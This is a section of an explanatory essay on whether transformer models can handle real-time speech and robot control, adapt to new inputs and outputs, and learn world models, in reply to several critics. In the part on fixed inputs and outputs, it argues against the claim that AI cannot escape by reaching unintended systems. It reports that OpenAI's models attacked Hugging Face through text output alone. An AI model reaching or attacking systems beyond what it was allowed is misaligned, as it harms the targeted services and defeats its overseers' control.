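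Responding in real time limits how much computation the model can do. It must process new input and produce the next stretch of output within 200 milliseconds, or the conversation stutters. Thinking Machines' model activates 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters for each token, and the company says its larger models are too slow for this use. That pace leaves no time for long written reasoning, so the company runs another model in the background. This model receives the whole conversation, thinks or searches for as long as it needs, and sends back results for the fast model to work into its speech. People also find it hard to do long division while keeping up a conversation, but a person who stops talking to think can still notice a fire alarm. With today's hardware, a transformer system seems to need two networks to reason at length while staying responsive. Very long sessions remain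 a problem because sound and video accumulate so quickly.

### Slow vision and fast hands

Controlling a robot requires faster responses than holding a conversation. The leading approach is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs movements. Most of these models run 3 to 10 times per second, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026), while industrial robot controllers need commands at least 500 times per second. The largest version of RT-2, one of these models, ran only one to three times per second.

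The gap matters less than it appears because different kinds of information change at different speeds. *Leap-VLA* (2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene, such as which objects are present and what the task requires, changes about once a second. Reacting to a slipping grip takes 20 to 50 updates a second. A robot can therefore use a large, slow network to interpret the scene and a small, fast one to control its movements. In Helix (2025), a system from the humanoid robot maker Figure, a 7-billion-parameter language-and-vision model ran 7 to 9 times a second, and an 80-million-parameter transformer turned the larger model's latest output into movements 200 times a second.

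The two parts are often linked through attention. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) explains that the large network processes the pictures and the instruction once and stores its keys and values. A smaller "action expert" with its own weights then attends to these in every round of flow matching. It produces a chunk, or series, of future movements instead of a single one, so the robot can keep moving while the network computes the next chunk.

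A robot that moves in chunks reacts late to changes around it. Suppose it makes 50 movements a second and its network needs 150 milliseconds to plan. The robot has to commit to its next eight movements, or 160 milliseconds, while it waits. If a child's hand appears just after the camera takes a picture, the plan being prepared doesn't account for the hand. The next picture, 160 milliseconds later, includes it, but the plan based on that picture takes another 160 milliseconds to take effect. In the worst case, the robot reacts after about 320 milliseconds. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, so this delay is tolerable, but a robot that carried out a full second's chunk before looking again would be dangerous.

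Replanning more often shortens the blind period but requires more computation and creates more joins between chunks, where the movement can jerk. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) describes this trade-off. A common remedy is to keep the movements the robot has already committed to and have the network plan the rest to follow smoothly. Another is to plan for the moment when the new movements will begin, not the moment when the picture was taken. *FutureRTC* (2026) adds a small network that forecasts conditions at that moment from the old picture and the movements under way. In *Leap-VLA*'s deployment tests, the fast part of the system scored highest, at 97.1%, when it replanned at every control step and reused the large network's stored result for several steps at a time.

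Fixed-depth networks can therefore control a moving arm, but they need a fast part that reacts and a slow part that understands, and engineers currently design this split by hand. *KerColle* still counts slow computation as a failure of these models at high-frequency control, so the objection about real-time action is now about the limits of computing hardware, which are a matter of cost.

### Are the inputs and outputs fixed for good?

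Sublime notes that the designers of every neural network choose the structure of its input and output layers before training. If they change either layer, he claims, training has to start again from scratch. He adds that the early layers learn to extract particular features, which further limits the useful inputs, since layers that tell cats from dogs won't suit medical scans. He therefore considers it "absolutely impossible" for an AI to escape by connecting to systems it was not supposed to reach, as in science fiction.

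The claim about retraining was wrong when the paper appeared in January 2024. Two years earlier, DeepMind had built Flamingo from a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only from text. It kept every one of those weights as it was and inserted new cross-attention layers between the old ones. If $x$ is a text vector and $v$ stands for the vectors from a picture, each new layer computes

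$$x + \tanh(\alpha)\, \mathrm{CrossAttention}(x, v)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number that starts at zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the enlarged network at first behaves exactly as the old one did. Training then adjusts $\alpha$ and the other new weights until the pictures become useful. The finished model could answer questions about images, and it had learned to do so without relearning English. Engineers call such additions adapters. Others are simpler still, and consist of little more than a matrix that translates the output of an image network into vectors that a language model can read.

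The other answer to Sublime is that some interfaces are general. A model that takes in screenshots and outputs clicks and keystrokes can operate any program that a person can, including programs written after its training ended. This uses many tokens. Google recommends its highest resolution for such work, at up to 2,240 tokens per image, and a million-token window would hold fewer than 450 screenshots at that size. A command line uses fewer tokens and gives access to even more systems. OpenAI's models needed no new output layer to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that an AI that outputs only text can connect to systems it was not supposed to reach.

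Robot models have also moved towards flexible formats. *Rho* (2026) describes a model that represents a robot's state and movements as up to 32 numbers, which can stand for joint angles or the position of a hand, on one arm or several. Its chunk length and control rate are settings that can change between training runs.

Sublime is still right that a small change in what a format means can ruin performance even when the format itself stays the same. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests robot models in simulation after changes to the hardware. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, observes the scene once every eight movements, or every 400 milliseconds at its usual 20 movements a second. At five movements a second, the same eight took 1.6 seconds, and the model failed at nearly everything. Moving without a new observation accounted for about 78% of the loss. Closing the gripper, which had taken about six movements,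 now took less than one, so the coordination the model had learned no longer applied. By contrast, a person who switches from a light car to a heavy one adapts within a few streets. Another model, π0.5, observes the scene after every five movements, and more of its loss came from running out of time. How often the software lets a model observe the scene can therefore matter as much as the model's weights.

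A network also can't give itself a new sense on demand. Developers have to collect examples that pair the new signal with data the network can already process, and then train an adapter. Until then, the model has to receive the signal through an existing channel, for instance as numbers in text or as a graph on a screen. People similarly see infrared light by using a camera that turns it into visible colours. This kind of translation works but can be too slow or too coarse for some uses. These constraints limit how quickly and how finely an AI can connect to something new, rather than setting the hard boundary Sublime describes on what it can ever connect to.

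### The honey bee objection

Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, attack transformers from the other side. They grant that these models can control robots and ask why it takes so much to do it. A honey bee has fewer than a million neurons and, judging by the fruit fly, fewer than half a billion synapses. It navigates over several kilometres after about 20 minutes of practice flights around the hive. It also finds food, coordinates with its hive mates and raises the next generation, on a tiny amount of power. Marshall and Barron put this down to structure. The insect brain has specialised modules, including one that reads the pattern of polarised light in the sky and another that keeps track of the direction in which the animal is facing. A transformer has the same block throughout and must learn everything from data. (Marshall is a founder of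 and shareholder in Opteran Technologies, which sells robot software modelled on insect brains, and Barron is an unpaid adviser to it.)

The comparison of training times is unfair to transformers, as the two partly acknowledge when they describe evolution as pre-training on a planetary scale, over hundreds of millions of years. In terms of Chollet's formula, a bee has enormous priors $P$ and needs little experience $E$. They reply that engineers can copy the finished brain without repeating the process that produced it. If so, copying the brain would be a cheaper way to build a flying robot, and might well be a better one, but it would not show that a transformer can't learn to fly.

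Their figures for computation have also held up only in part. They put the gap between language models and object-detection networks at four orders of magnitude, but that compares the largest language model they mention (405 billion weights) with the smallest detector (10 million). The smallest language model has only about 100 times as many weights as the largest detector. Since then, Figure has run both parts of Helix on chips inside the robot, which weakens the claim that such models need a remote data centre. The shortage of robot data, which Marshall and Barron expected to be more acute than the shortage of text, remains a serious constraint. OpenVLA-OFT's collapse at an unfamiliar control rate also fits their description of models that are unreliable outside their training data.

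Marshall and Barron argue that because control in a transformer flows only forwards, such systems are "structurally incapable of reliable metacognition", meaning that they can't inspect their own decisions and catch a mistake before acting. A human colleague can explain an error, they say, whereas a robot's explanation would have no causal connection to what went wrong. This is a fair description of one pass that turns a picture into a movement. But a model that writes down a plan and reads it back can revise the plan before it moves, and some robot models, such as GraspVLA, already write out what they perceive before they act. Whether the written text truly causes the movement is a separate and harder question, which also arises for people. Marshall and Barron also count the bee as fully autonomous, although by their own account it lacks declarative reasoning, so it can't explain its errors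 either.

### LeCun's alternative

Marshall and Barron also say that transformers lack models of how the world works. LeCun thinks the same of language models and proposes a different training goal. A generative model learns by predicting raw data, such as the next word or the missing pixels. For video, this wastes effort on details that nobody could predict. A camera pointed at a tree in the wind records thousands of leaves, and a network that tries to get each one right learns little about wind. LeCun's design, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), predicts a summary that can omit the individual leaves. According to Transformer, he imagines it working alongside another system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons elsewhere.

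Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the best-known test of the idea on a robot. In training, software hides large parts of a video. An encoder $E$ turns the visible parts $x$ into vectors, and a predictor $P$ tries to work out the vectors for the hidden parts. Training reduces

$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $y$ is the complete video, $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the comparison covers only the hidden places. (If the encoder learned to give the same vector for everything, the error would be zero and the model useless. The slow copy, which training doesn't adjust directly, helps to prevent this.) Meta trained the system on more than a million hours of video, without labels.

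Both $E$ and $P$ are transformers. They cut the video into patches, give each patch a position in time and space, and pass them through a fixed stack of layers. LeCun's dispute with the makers of language models is therefore about what a network should predict and from what data, and has little to do with feed-forward wiring or token sequences. Other world models (networks that predict how an environment responds to actions) use the same components. *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists several with transformers at their core, including IRIS, which predicts one discrete token after another much as a language model does. The paper's own design reuses a transformer block several times for each prediction. Older world models often used recurrent networks, so the field has, if anything, been moving towards the design that critics say rules out general intelligence.

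To control a robot, Meta trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms and records of how the arms moved. It takes the current scene and a proposed movement and predicts the summary of the scene that would follow. A user supplies a picture of the goal. The software tries hundreds of random movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, generates similar ones, and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes the best movement, and the software plans the next one from a new view of the scene.

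Meta tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these tasks, people also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, so the system did not have to work out the order of the steps. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The results are impressive given how little robot data the system used and that the robot had never handled these objects, but moving one object in a tidy room is much simpler than housework.

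It was also very slow, taking about 16 seconds to choose one movement. In Meta's comparison, planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts the video itself, took about four minutes per movement, which supports LeCun's reasoning. But the vision-language-action models, which skip the search and go straight from picture to movement, act dozens of times a second. They learn their movements by imitation, while V-JEPA 2 can compare the consequences of movements nobody has demonstrated. Whether speed or this ability matters more probably depends on how unfamiliar the task is.

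Errors compound in world models, as LeCun finds they do in language models. Lu and colleagues call this a persistent problem across all the approaches they survey. Predicting a summary that omits details such as leaves should help, because there is less to get wrong. V-JEPA 2's robot mostly avoids the problem by looking at the real scene after each movement. Someone planning a week's work in advance can't do this, because they have to predict hundreds of steps before taking the first.
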